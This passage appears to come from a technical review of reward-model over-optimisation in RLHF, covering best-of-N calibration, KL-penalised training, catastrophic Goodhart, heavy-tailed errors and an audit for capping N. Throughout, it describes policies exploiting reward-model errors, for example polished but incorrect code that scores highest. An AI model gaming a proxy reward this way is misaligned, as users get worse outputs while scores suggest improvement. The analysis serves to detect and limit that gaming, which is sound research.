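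Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss. At each training step the network processes a batch of pairs, and the penalty is

λ × (average score of all responses in the batch)²

where λ sets its strength. The aim is to stop a few extreme scores from dragging the average away from zero, and hidden-state norms did vary less with the penalty.

The paper's explanation of why the penalty works is inconsistent. Its formula penalizes the square of the batch's average score. The derivative of that penalty is the same for every score in the batch, so it pushes all scores equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. A batch with scores of +10 and −10 would incur no penalty. But the gradient printed in the paper is proportional to each individual score, so it pushes hardest on the outliers. That gradient belongs to a different method, which penalizes the average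 of the squared scores. The measured effect may still be real, but its cause is less clear.

The improvements on unfamiliar data were small. When both the prompts and the response models were new, τ rose from 0.507 to 0.521 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model and from 0.5566 to 0.5573 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen one. Two other variants give some support to the hypothesis. A loss that widens the gaps more than the standard loss does performed worse than it in both cases. But a loss that divides out the size of the scores did worst of all, so the size apparently carries useful information and mildly restraining it is better than removing it.

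The results were clearer in policy training, where the team used reward models with 3 billion parameters to optimise a smaller policy. The gold score rose throughout training with the regularised reward model, but with the standard one it stopped improving halfway through while the proxy score kept rising. Hong and colleagues suggest that the standard model gave a poor signal in the high-score region, where hidden-state norms tend to be large.

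They also tried the method on an 8-billion-parameter model and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs graded by difficulty.

| Penalty strength λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

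The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. This may still be an improvement, because the benchmark's developers found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the resulting policy, while accuracy on easy pairs hardly predicts it at all. The unpenalised model was another team's released checkpoint, so other training details could explain some of the difference. But the steady change across the three penalty strengths suggests that the penalty itself matters.

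A policy trained with the middle setting won 9.02% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark judged by GPT-4, compared with 8.41% for a policy trained with the unpenalised model. The abstract's "7% increase in win rate" is relative, and the absolute gain is 0.6 percentage points. The answers also became 39% shorter, which was a bigger change than the gain in win rate.

These experiments are good evidence that training inflates some scores, but they don't show how much of the inflation is due to scarcity, because none of them varied how many training pairs came from the upper tail.

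### Accuracy at high scores

The claim that scarce data causes errors at high scores dates to at least 2022, when Bai and colleagues wrote that their reward models became less calibrated and less robust as scores rose. They believed the cause was a lack of data at high scores. To support the point about calibration, they cite a plot of accuracy against the gap between two scores, but this plot doesn't show how calibration changes when both scores are high. Another test in the same paper addresses the question more directly.

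The team kept only comparisons in which both responses scored above some threshold and measured how often the reward model agreed with the labellers. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They name three effects that could contribute: telling sophisticated responses apart may take more ability, the dataset has fewer excellent responses to learn from, and two high-scoring responses will have similar scores.

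Similar scores alone could explain a large drop in accuracy. Suppose that the proxy scores for each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and that the reward model's predicted win rates are exactly right. The model would then agree with the labellers on 72% of random pairs, which is also what the team's fitted formula gives for a model with 100 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons. Its accuracy would fall to about 60% on pairs with both responses in the top 10%, and to about 58% on pairs with both in the top 1%. A reward model with no errors would therefore show the same kind of decline. The 2022 test also applied one threshold to all prompts, so raising it changed the mix of prompts.

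Comparing high-scoring pairs with ordinary pairs that have the same score gap would remove the effect of how close the scores are, but it would not separate the effect of harder judgements from that of scarce data. Separating those two would require keeping the test pairs fixed and changing only the number of high-scoring pairs in training.

The team also tested its final reward model on three kinds of held-out data. Its accuracy was 74% on responses from the original model, 70% on those from rejection sampling and 67% on those from policies optimised in the weekly rounds. Scarcity alone can't explain the drop from 74% to 70%, because rejection sampling had supplied more of the helpfulness comparisons than the original model. Closer scores or harder judgements must account for at least some of that difference. The optimised policies had the fewest comparisons, so scarcity could have contributed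 to the further drop to 67%. Bai and colleagues took the figures as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart.

### Predicted and actual preferences

To test more directly whether a policy had improved as much as its proxy score predicted, the team had crowdworkers compare snapshots of the policy from different stages of training. The team then converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. One point of proxy score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The ratings predicted from the proxy scores were significantly higher than those calculated from the crowdworkers' choices.

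Part of the discrepancy came from a difference between the conversations. To predict the ratings, the team had each snapshot write a single response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworker tests, the snapshots under comparison wrote every turn. When the team applied the reward model to the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. This distribution shift in the preceding conversations need not involve the upper tail, so the original discrepancy overstates how badly the reward model judged high-scoring responses.

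The team also considered whether the discrepancy arose because preferences don't add up as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, A should beat B 88% of the time, B should beat C 88% of the time, and A should beat C 98% of the time. A's real win rate against C could be lower even if the first two figures are right. To check whether the problem lay in the size of the scores, the team recalculated the ratings using only which response the reward model scored higher. This made little difference. The remaining discrepancy probably reflects real errors in the reward model, but the test can't show whether more tail data would have prevented them.

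### Two reward models from one dataset

The split-data experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of limited data. Bai and colleagues randomly split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one reward model and used the other only to score the policy's responses. The two models' scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

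Each reward model's score can be thought of as the true reward plus two errors, one that both models share and one that comes from its own half of the data. Optimising against the first model also selects responses on which that model's own error is high. The second model's own error is unrelated to this selection, so it averages out to roughly zero. The difference between the two scores then measures the first model's own error on the selected responses, much like the 1.6 points in the example with 100 equally good options.

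Hard judgements and similar scores can make this error larger, but it would disappear with unlimited data, because two models trained on enough labels from the same source would converge to the same scores. The divergence is therefore a clearer sign of too little data than the drop in accuracy above a threshold. However, two networks can also disagree because of randomness in training, even on identical data.

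The second model's score diverged late, which suggests that the peculiar error grows as the policy moves toward high scores, as one would expect if the data there are thin. If the error were equally large at all scores, the second model's score should have lagged by a constant share of the gain from the beginning. But the divergence may also have come late because the policy needed time to find the reward model's quirks.

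The experiment can't detect errors that the two halves share, which is why the team calls it "not conclusive". If both halves lack very long answers, both reward models may overrate length in the same way and still agree perfectly. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that a high score is right. The experiment also didn't vary the number of tail pairs. The same project changed the data mix directly in a controlled comparison of policies trained on equally large datasets, which is better evidence on whether tail samples themselves help.

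## Working out what tail errors cost under optimisation

An error at the top of the proxy ranking barely reduces true reward until optimisation is strong enough to select responses from there. The loss then depends on how hard the developer optimises and which responses have inflated scores. For best-of-N, the calibration curve Q(u) is enough to calculate this loss exactly.

### Best-of-N as a weighted average

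The selected response's quantile has density N·u^(N−1) because a response at quantile u wins only if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N responses could be the winner. Averaging the true reward over this density gives

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

where V(N) is the expected true reward of the selected response. The derivation assumes independent draws and no ties. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so doubling every score, or squeezing the scores into a narrow range without changing their order, leaves V(N) the same.

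Suppose that true reward runs from 0 to 1 and that the reward model ranks responses perfectly, with Q(u) = u. Then V(N) = N/(N+1), which rises steadily from 0.5 toward 1. Now suppose that the top 1% of responses are worthless and everything else stays the same. Q(u) is zero above 0.99, so the integral stops there:

V(N) = ∫₀^0.99 N·u^N du = N/(N+1) × 0.99^(N+1)

The factor N/(N+1) is the benefit of having more responses to choose from. The other factor is close to the chance that none of the draws comes from the worthless 1%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a fault ten times smaller.

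| N | No fault | Top 1% worthless | Top 0.1% worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

With the 1% fault, the expected true reward peaks at 0.81, at N = 9 and N = 10. From N = 69 onward, best-of-N does worse than returning a single random response. Yet this reward model would pick the better of two random responses about 98% of the time, so it would look excellent on an ordinary accuracy test.

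Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more draw. An extra draw changes the outcome only if it beats the best of the first N. A rise or fall in Q at quantile u is therefore weighted by u^N·(1 − u), the probability that the first N draws all lie below u and the new one lies above it. This weight is largest at u = N/(N+1). In the example with the 1% fault, a tenth draw gains 0.009 by reaching better ordinary responses and loses 0.009 by sometimes landing in the worthless 1%. A 65th draw gains only 0.0002 and loses 0.005.

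They use this result to prove that V(N) never has more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, so does V(N), and a developer who sees V(N) start to fall has no reason to expect it to rise again. The curve averaged over a set of prompts can still have several peaks, for instance if easy prompts peak early and hard ones peak late.

### Faults that small tests miss

Take two reward models whose calibration curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ. Best-of-N can give different results for the two only when the winner comes from that fraction, so their expected true rewards differ by at most

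(range of true reward) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

which is never more than Nδ times the range. Gui and colleagues call this the invisible-tail lemma. If δ is 0.1%, the fault can cost at most 0.4% of the range at N = 4 and 6% at N = 64, but 63% at N = 1,000. Its full effect appears only once N is around 1/δ or higher.

A curve that is still rising at the largest N tested can fall at larger N. For any test size and any margin, however small, a reward model can have a fault that changes the measured results by less than that margin but eventually makes the selected outputs no better than average as N grows.

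However, the best N can be well below 1/δ. In the worked case it is close to 1/√δ, which is about 10 for the 1% fault and 31 for the 0.1% fault. With a perfect ranking, one more draw adds roughly 1/N² to the expected reward, while the fault removes roughly δ per draw. The two balance when N is near 1/√δ. Beyond that, each draw adds less than the fault removes, so the expected reward falls even though the fault's total effect is still small.

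Small faults are also hard to see in training. Of the 88,000 responses in the 44,000-pair example, only about 88 would lie in the top 0.1%. If these were worthless, they would be labelled worse than ordinary responses in most of their pairs. But those pairs would make up only about 0.2% of the data, so a network that failed to fit their labels could still have a low average loss.

### Training with a KL penalty

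*Chasing the Tail* does a similar calculation for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's base probability by exp(score/λ). The paper represents the reward model's error as a function f that turns a response's true reward into its proxy score. Theorem 1 assumes that true reward and proxy score are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base policy, so f can change how responses are ranked but not the overall distribution of scores.

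Since the proxy score is uniform, it equals its own quantile u, and the true reward at that score is Q(u). In the notation used here, the theorem gives

expected true reward = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·e^(u/λ) du / (λ(e^(1/λ) − 1))

This is again a weighted average of the calibration curve, and only the weights differ from those of best-of-N. The theorem also gives the KL divergence, which is the same for every f:

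((1/λ − 1)e^(1/λ) + 1) / (e^(1/λ) − 1) − log λ − log(e^(1/λ) − 1)

For small λ, this divergence is close to log(1/λ) − 1. Best-of-N with N = 1/λ has nearly the same divergence and puts nearly the same weights on the top of the ranking. A fault that ruins best-of-64 therefore also ruins penalised training at λ = 1/64.

Measuring true reward on a uniform scale is mostly harmless, because any continuous measure of quality becomes uniform when replaced with ranks. The expected true reward is then the win rate, the chance of beating a random response from the base policy. Assuming that proxy scores are uniform is a stronger assumption, because it rules out a few enormous scores. Such scores could dominate penalised training, which depends on the scores themselves, but their size would not affect best-of-N, which depends only on ranks.

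The paper compares several error patterns. In "top c% wrong", the reward model reverses the order of the best c% of responses and ranks the rest correctly. In "worst c% wrong", it reverses the order of the worst c% instead. The table gives win rates calculated from the theorem. It also includes a pattern that is not in the paper, in which the worst 1% of responses get the highest scores and all others move down slightly.

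| λ | KL (nats) | No error | Top 10% reversed | Worst 90% reversed | Worst 1% placed on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 90.0% | 89.0% | 64.2% | 81.5% |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 98.0% | 91.9% | 97.4% | 59.7% |
| 0.004 | 4.5 | 99.6% | 90.4% | 99.6% | 8.8% |
| 0.001 | 5.9 | 99.9% | 90.1% | 99.9% | 0.9% |

The column for the worst 90% supports one of the paper's main claims. A reward model that ranks the best 10% correctly and reverses the rest is nearly as good as a perfect one once the divergence reaches 3 nats. Reversing just the worst 10% never lowers the win rate by more than about 0.01 percentage points.

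Reversing the top 10% lowers the win rate only slightly as the divergence grows, from a peak of about 92.5% to 90%, whereas *Chasing the Tail* also claims that errors in the high-reward region make it "collapse". In general, reversing the top fraction c gives a limiting win rate of 1 − c, because the highest proxy score goes to the response at quantile 1 − c of true reward, which is still good if c is small. Reversing the top half makes the win rate peak at about 63% and return to 50%, no better than the base policy. The win rate falls further only if c is even larger or if poor responses enter the top band, as in the last column.

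The difference matters for deciding which data to collect. The theorem's exponential weight falls on high proxy scores. In the "top c% wrong" pattern, the responses with high proxy scores also have high true reward, so the pattern can't show which of the two tails matters. The last column separates the tails, and the damage comes from poor responses with high proxy scores. Ranking excellent responses correctly is enough only if nothing bad scores above them, which can't be checked with a dataset of only excellent responses.

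Win rates also hide rare disasters, since even the worst possible response can lose only one comparison. Suppose a policy wins 98% of its comparisons, and a tail error then makes it give dangerous advice once in every thousand responses. The win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, to 97.9%. Over a million single-response conversations, about a thousand people would still get dangerous advice. A developer who cares about such cases has to count them separately or use a measure of true reward that gives them a large negative value.

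### How the shape of the error decides the outcome

So far we have taken the calibration curve as given. To see where its shape comes from, suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus an error that is independent of the true reward. A very high score could then come from a good response with a fairly large error or from a bad response with an even larger one. The rarer the larger error is compared with the smaller one, the more likely it is that a response with a very high score is good.

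Suppose half of the responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. A good response needs an error of 9 to score 10, and a bad one needs an error of 10. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so a response that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With Laplace error, the probability falls by the same factor for each extra point of error. With heavy-tailed error, the errors that good and bad responses need to reach the same score become almost equally likely as that score grows, so a high score is hardly any evidence of quality.

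The table gives the chance that a response with a given score is good. The heavy-tailed example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In the last column the error is Gaussian but twice as wide for bad responses as for good ones, so it is no longer independent of true reward.

| Proxy score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t | Gaussian, wider for bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
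| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

Gui and colleagues prove that the first three patterns hold whenever true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. As N grows, the true reward from best-of-N approaches its maximum if the error is Gaussian, levels off between the base policy's average and the maximum if the error is Laplace, and eventually returns to the base policy's average if the error is heavy-tailed.

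Improvement under Gaussian error can be very slow. If true reward is spread evenly over its range, the gap to the maximum eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log N), so going from 100 draws to 10,000 closes only about 29% of the remaining gap. Under heavy-tailed error, the best N can be small. For the example with half good and half bad responses, exact calculation gives a best N of 11 when the error follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and 22 to 24 with five. Making the error wider or narrower barely changes the best N, but it does change the expected true reward at that N.

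Simulations by Gui and colleagues agree with the theory over the range they tested. For each setting, they drew 20,000 sets of up to 512 responses. With Gaussian error the true reward rose throughout, and with Laplace error there was no statistically supported fall. When the error followed a Student's t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom, the true reward peaked and then fell at every correlation they tried between proxy score and true reward, though a higher correlation made the fall later and smaller. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

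Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to return the true quality of the selected responses to the average under strong optimisation. If 99.9% of the errors are Gaussian and 0.1% are heavy-tailed, the heavy-tailed errors eventually account for nearly all of the most extreme scores. Making them rarer only delays the return to the average. This mixture reasonably describes a reward model that is usually accurate but occasionally makes a gross mistake about an unfamiliar kind of response.

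The last column of the table is the most worrying because selection does worse than random choice even though the error has no heavy tails. About 1.2% of all responses in that example score above 4, and about 94% of those are bad. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Gaussian error whose spread depends on true reward. As N grows, the true reward of the best-of-N response converges to the level where the error is widest. If that level is below average, strong selection does worse than no selection. Of six simulated settings where the error was widest for the poorest responses, four showed a clear fall in true reward by N = 512. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations. In one of those four settings, the reward model still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

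Scarce data can produce uneven errors of this kind. In the earlier example of uneven coverage, one of the rarely compared options almost always got the top score. If rarely compared responses tend to be bad, perhaps because the base policy seldom produces them and no labeller has rejected them, selecting the highest-scoring response favours bad ones.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the base policy, can fail to protect against heavy-tailed error. A distribution is heavy-tailed here if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average proxy score above the target.

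The proof constructs such a policy by raising the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and otherwise copying the base policy. Each response above the threshold scores at least t, so together these responses add at least about c to the average score, however rare they are.

For example, suppose the base policy's scores average zero and exceed a large t with probability 1/t³. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the new policy scores above 1,000 in 1% of its responses. This raises the average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the base policy. With t = 1,000,000, only one response in 100,000 has to score above t, and the same 15-point gain requires just 0.0003 nats. If the base policy's scores instead exceeded t with probability e^(−t), a gain of about 10 points would require close to 10 nats at either threshold.

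Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy gains almost no true reward. The average proxy score can therefore grow without limit while true reward stays at the base policy's level. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though the name may be misleading, since the policy merely fails to improve. The outcome would also be hard to notice. If one response in 100,000 differed from what the base policy would produce, a test of 1,000 responses would have only a 1% chance of including such a response.

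The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. In the example with t = 1,000,000, the base policy produces a suitable response about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, and reinforcement learning can't reinforce a response it never samples. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy score and the KL divergence would both grow, leaving room for true reward to grow too. They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL limit. They expect that once the average score is high, the policy will gain more by giving up some quality for more extreme errors, so true reward will end near the base level.

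Bounding the proxy score would rule out the construction, but it can introduce another error when true reward has a heavy tail. The paper's example is a stock-trading system whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range, so that a ruinous loss would be penalised no more than a large one.

The result is much more favourable when the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if true reward has no upper limit, the ideal policy's true reward then rises without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. They find that the error's tail matters in the same way when the optimiser accepts any response above a score threshold. Raising the threshold raises true reward indefinitely if the error is sufficiently light-tailed. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of true reward is sufficiently lighter, raising the threshold eventually brings true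 reward back to the average. Independent Gaussian error causes no over-optimisation in this theory or in the one for best-of-N, although only the best-of-N theory has a ceiling on true reward.

### What open reward models looked like

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real proxy scores have heavy tails, using two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, which indicates light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent what a language model writes.

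Random sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed for attacking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts, but its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of average proxy score for 13.4 nats of KL divergence. Catastrophic Goodhart requires a large gain in proxy score for a small KL divergence.

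This is moderate evidence against heavy tails in those two reward models. A sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about anything rarer than 1 in 16,000, and could easily miss a small amount of heavy-tailed error. The search went much further into the tail, but it covered one reward model and only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The measurements are also of scores rather than errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that two heavy-tailed quantities could in principle add up to a light-tailed score, though they consider this unlikely.

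### Why over-optimisation happens anyway

Over-optimisation happens both in the gold-model experiment and in practice, though the theorems seem to imply that it shouldn't if real errors are light-tailed. The assumption most likely to be wrong is independence. In extremal Goodhart, as with the reward model that overrates long answers, the error depends on the kind of response the policy gives, rather than behaving like random noise added to every response.

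Kwa and colleagues accept that independence seems to fail in practice, and they give a counterexample to show how easily the favourable result fails without it. True reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses whose true reward is within one standard deviation of the average have a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. A response outside the middle group scores above 6 only if its true reward is above 6, which happens about once in a billion draws. A response from the middle group with a large positive error scores above 6 about once in 800 draws, so almost all responses that score this high come from the middle group.

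They give the limiting true reward in this example as 0, the average. It should be 1, because better responses within the middle group are still more likely to get very high scores, and the best of them have a true reward of 1. Their conclusion doesn't depend on the exact limit. With independent error of the same size, true reward would rise without bound, but removing the error from the best and worst responses, which sounds like an improvement, stops the rise.

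They explain over-optimisation by this dependence. A policy that seeks large errors may activate features in the reward model that people dislike, so true reward falls rather than just failing to rise. They also mention two alternatives. Better search methods might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models in the gold-model experiment might have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not.

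Dependence is probably the best of these explanations, because it does not require an unusual distribution of scores. Gaussian error that has higher variance for bad responses can push true reward below the average, even though a histogram of the scores looks unremarkable. Checking whether proxy scores have a heavy tail is therefore not enough. A developer also needs to know whether the high-scoring responses are good, which requires true-reward labels from the upper tail.

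### Errors that do no harm

Not every error in a reward model is worth fixing. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how errors affect policy-gradient training, the family of reinforcement-learning methods that includes PPO. Their theory uses a simplified policy with a single prompt, a finite list of outputs and exact gradients instead of estimates from samples. In the simplest version, each output has an adjustable number called a logit that sets its probability, and the logit grows at the rate

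(current probability) × (proxy score − current average proxy score)

Optimisation makes an output less likely to be produced if it scores below the average, whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. Errors in the scores of such outputs are therefore usually harmless, unless one of the outputs is actually the best.

Because the formula includes the current probability, errors on very rare outputs have little effect at first, but the guarantee covers only a limited amount of training. Suppose scores lie between −1 and 1, the vectors that represent the outputs have length at most 1, and the erroneous scores are allowed to change the policy's output probabilities by at most one percentage point in total. For one unit of training time, the guarantee then covers errors on outputs with a combined initial probability below about 1 in 2.2 million. For two units, the limit falls to about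 1 in 49 billion. As with the invisible tail in best-of-N, rare faults are safe to ignore only while optimisation is weak enough. The guarantee doesn't establish when a fault begins to matter, so it may be overly cautious.

Some reward model errors can speed up training. Suppose the best output has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1%, a mediocre output has a true reward of 0.8 and a starting probability of 10%, and all others have a true reward of −1. If the reward model scores every output correctly, the mediocre output's logit initially grows about 89 times as fast as the best output's, because the mediocre output is much more likely. The policy soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, and takes a long time to shift to the best one. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1, the policy learns the best output without this delay. Shang and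 colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

This benefit depends on how the outputs are related. If the best and mediocre outputs have similar internal representations, learning one also makes the other more likely, so the mediocre output need not be an obstacle. The same theory also predicts that a bad output with a middling proxy score can delay training if it is common at the start, even when a better output has a higher score.

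Experiments with real language models give the idea some support. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half the reward for satisfying either one sometimes led it to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both could then teach it both. In some cases the opposite happened, so withholding partial credit does not always help.

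They also used the theory to adjust ranking accuracy, the usual test of a reward model. The adjusted measure ignores a mistake when all the worse responses score below the policy's average. They tested it on four language models, each trained with 13 reward models, and used another reward model to approximate the true reward. The adjusted measure generally predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, so mistakes about rare responses were probably not the main reason that ordinary accuracy predicted so poorly in these runs.

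Overrating a bad response is dangerous once the policy can find that response. How soon this happens depends on both the reward model and the policy's starting probabilities, so the same reward model can be safe for one policy and harmful for another.

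## Measuring accuracy in the tail and setting a limit on optimisation

A developer therefore has to test the reward model and the policy together, at the strength of optimisation they plan to use. Gui and colleagues designed an audit that does this for best-of-N. It checks whether the highest-scoring responses are actually good and caps N if they are not.

### The audit step by step

1. Draw K responses to each of many prompts from the policy. Score every response with the reward model, and find its true reward with a correctness check or human judges.
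2. Rank the K responses to each prompt by proxy score, then average the true reward at each rank across prompts. This gives K points on the calibration curve Q(u).
3. Calculate the tail excess, which is the average true reward in the upper tail minus the average over all responses. If it is negative, the highest-scoring responses are worse than a random response.
4. Calculate the expected true reward of best-of-N for each N up to K.
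5. Do steps 2 to 4 on half of the prompts. If the tail excess there is negative, take the N with the highest expected true reward as the cap. Otherwise keep the planned N.
6. Compare the capped and uncapped results on the other half of the prompts, then swap the halves and repeat.

Step 4 needs no new responses. In a random draw of N of the K responses, the response at rank j, counting from the lowest score, is the highest-scoring one with probability C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Summing the average true reward at each rank, weighted by this probability, estimates the true reward for best-of-N. The top rank has a weight of N/K, so at N = K the estimate depends on a single response per prompt.

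The split into halves matters because the N chosen on one set of prompts looks best partly by luck, just as one of several equally good options will get the top score by chance. Testing that N on the second half shows how much of the gain is real.

The width of the tail has to suit the planned N. In the earlier worked case, the top 1% of responses are worthless and the reward model ranks the rest perfectly. The average true reward in the top 12.5% is 0.86, so the tail excess at that width is +0.37, yet best-of-64 barely beats random choice. At a width of 1%, the tail excess is −0.49. A tail of roughly 1/N of the responses is a sensible choice, since the selected response usually comes from there.

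### How many labels it takes

A pool of 256 responses to each of 500 prompts has 128,000 responses, so the top 1% is 1,280 responses, or 2.56 per prompt on average. If half of these are correct, the standard error of the measured share is √(0.25/1,280), which is about 1.4 percentage points. A tail 3 points worse than average would be just about detectable. Splitting the prompts into halves raises the standard error to 2.0 points in each half.

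This calculation treats the 1,280 responses as independent, but responses to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. In the worst case, each prompt counts as a single observation and the standard error is 2.2 points. However, the tail excess compares the top responses with the average for the same prompts, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. Gui and colleagues used a pool of the same size for MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and resampled whole prompts to allow for clustering. For one reward model, the top 1% beat the average by 5.3 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 7.3, which implies a standard error of about 1 point.

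Having people judge 128,000 responses would cost much more than checking that many maths answers with a program. To measure the tail excess, the reward model must score every response, but people need to label only the 1,280 top-scoring responses and a random sample for comparison. If the random sample is the same size, the total is 2,560 labels and the standard error is about 2 points before accounting for clustering. Choosing a cap takes more labels because it also depends on the rest of the curve.

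### Where the tail failed

For a broader test, Gui and colleagues used public pools from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). Each prompt has 32 responses, all from one of four language models. There are about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and short Python programs (the MBPP+ benchmark). Testing 13 reward models on each task gives 65 combinations. The upper tail is the top four of the 32 responses, or 12.5%.

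Six combinations, all in code generation, had a negative tail excess. In the table, rank accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of pairs in which the model scores the better response higher.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Tail excess | Best N | Loss in correctness by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
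| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Only Eurus-7B met the team's strict definition of a rise followed by a fall. Its correctness peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 0.059 at N = 32 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.100). For four reward models the best N was 1, which means that picking a program at random worked better than using the reward model to select one. This differs from over-optimisation as usually described, because correctness did not rise first.

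The highest-scoring incorrect programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more often included a description of the function and prose around the code. They less often included examples or assertions that would test the code. Gui and colleagues point out that these are only correlations.

The readings depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B had a tail excess of +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B but −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the sign also varied between language models for the other five reward models. A developer who changes the policy therefore has to repeat the audit.

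The input format can also affect accuracy in the tail. On MATH-500, none of four reward models showed a statistically supported fall in correctness up to N = 256 when they received the question and answer in the normal format. But when the Tulu 3 reward model received only the answer, presented as a user's message, its best N dropped from 64 to 4, and correctness fell by 0.060 between N = 4 and N = 256. Its tail excess in the top 1% fell from +0.054 to −0.031. When the team kept the normal format but replaced the question with a placeholder, the tail excess was still +0.049. So the missing question alone doesn't explain the failure, and the changed chat format may have caused much of it.

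### Whether ordinary accuracy misses the problem

Each of the 65 combinations gave one reading per half, so there were 130 chances to predict whether a cap would help on the other half. The cap clearly helped in nine of them. Tail excess predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983. The AUC is the probability that a random case where the cap helped has a worse reading than a random case where it didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Rank accuracy did nearly as well, at 0.972, a difference within the margin of error. The spread of the scores alone, which requires no labels, had an AUC of 0.355.

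Four of the six failing reward models ranked incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not, and the other two did barely better than chance. An ordinary accuracy test on the policy's own programs would have revealed the problem in all six, which is evidence against the claim that ordinary accuracy misses it.

An average over many tasks might hide a reward model's low accuracy on one of them. In the PPE figures, Nemotron-340B has an accuracy of 49% on MBPP+ but averages 61% over the five tasks, and InternLM2-7B has 44% on MBPP+ but averages 60%. So a developer should probably start by measuring ordinary accuracy on the relevant task and policy, which takes less work than a full audit. Measuring tail excess adds information about which values of N are at risk.

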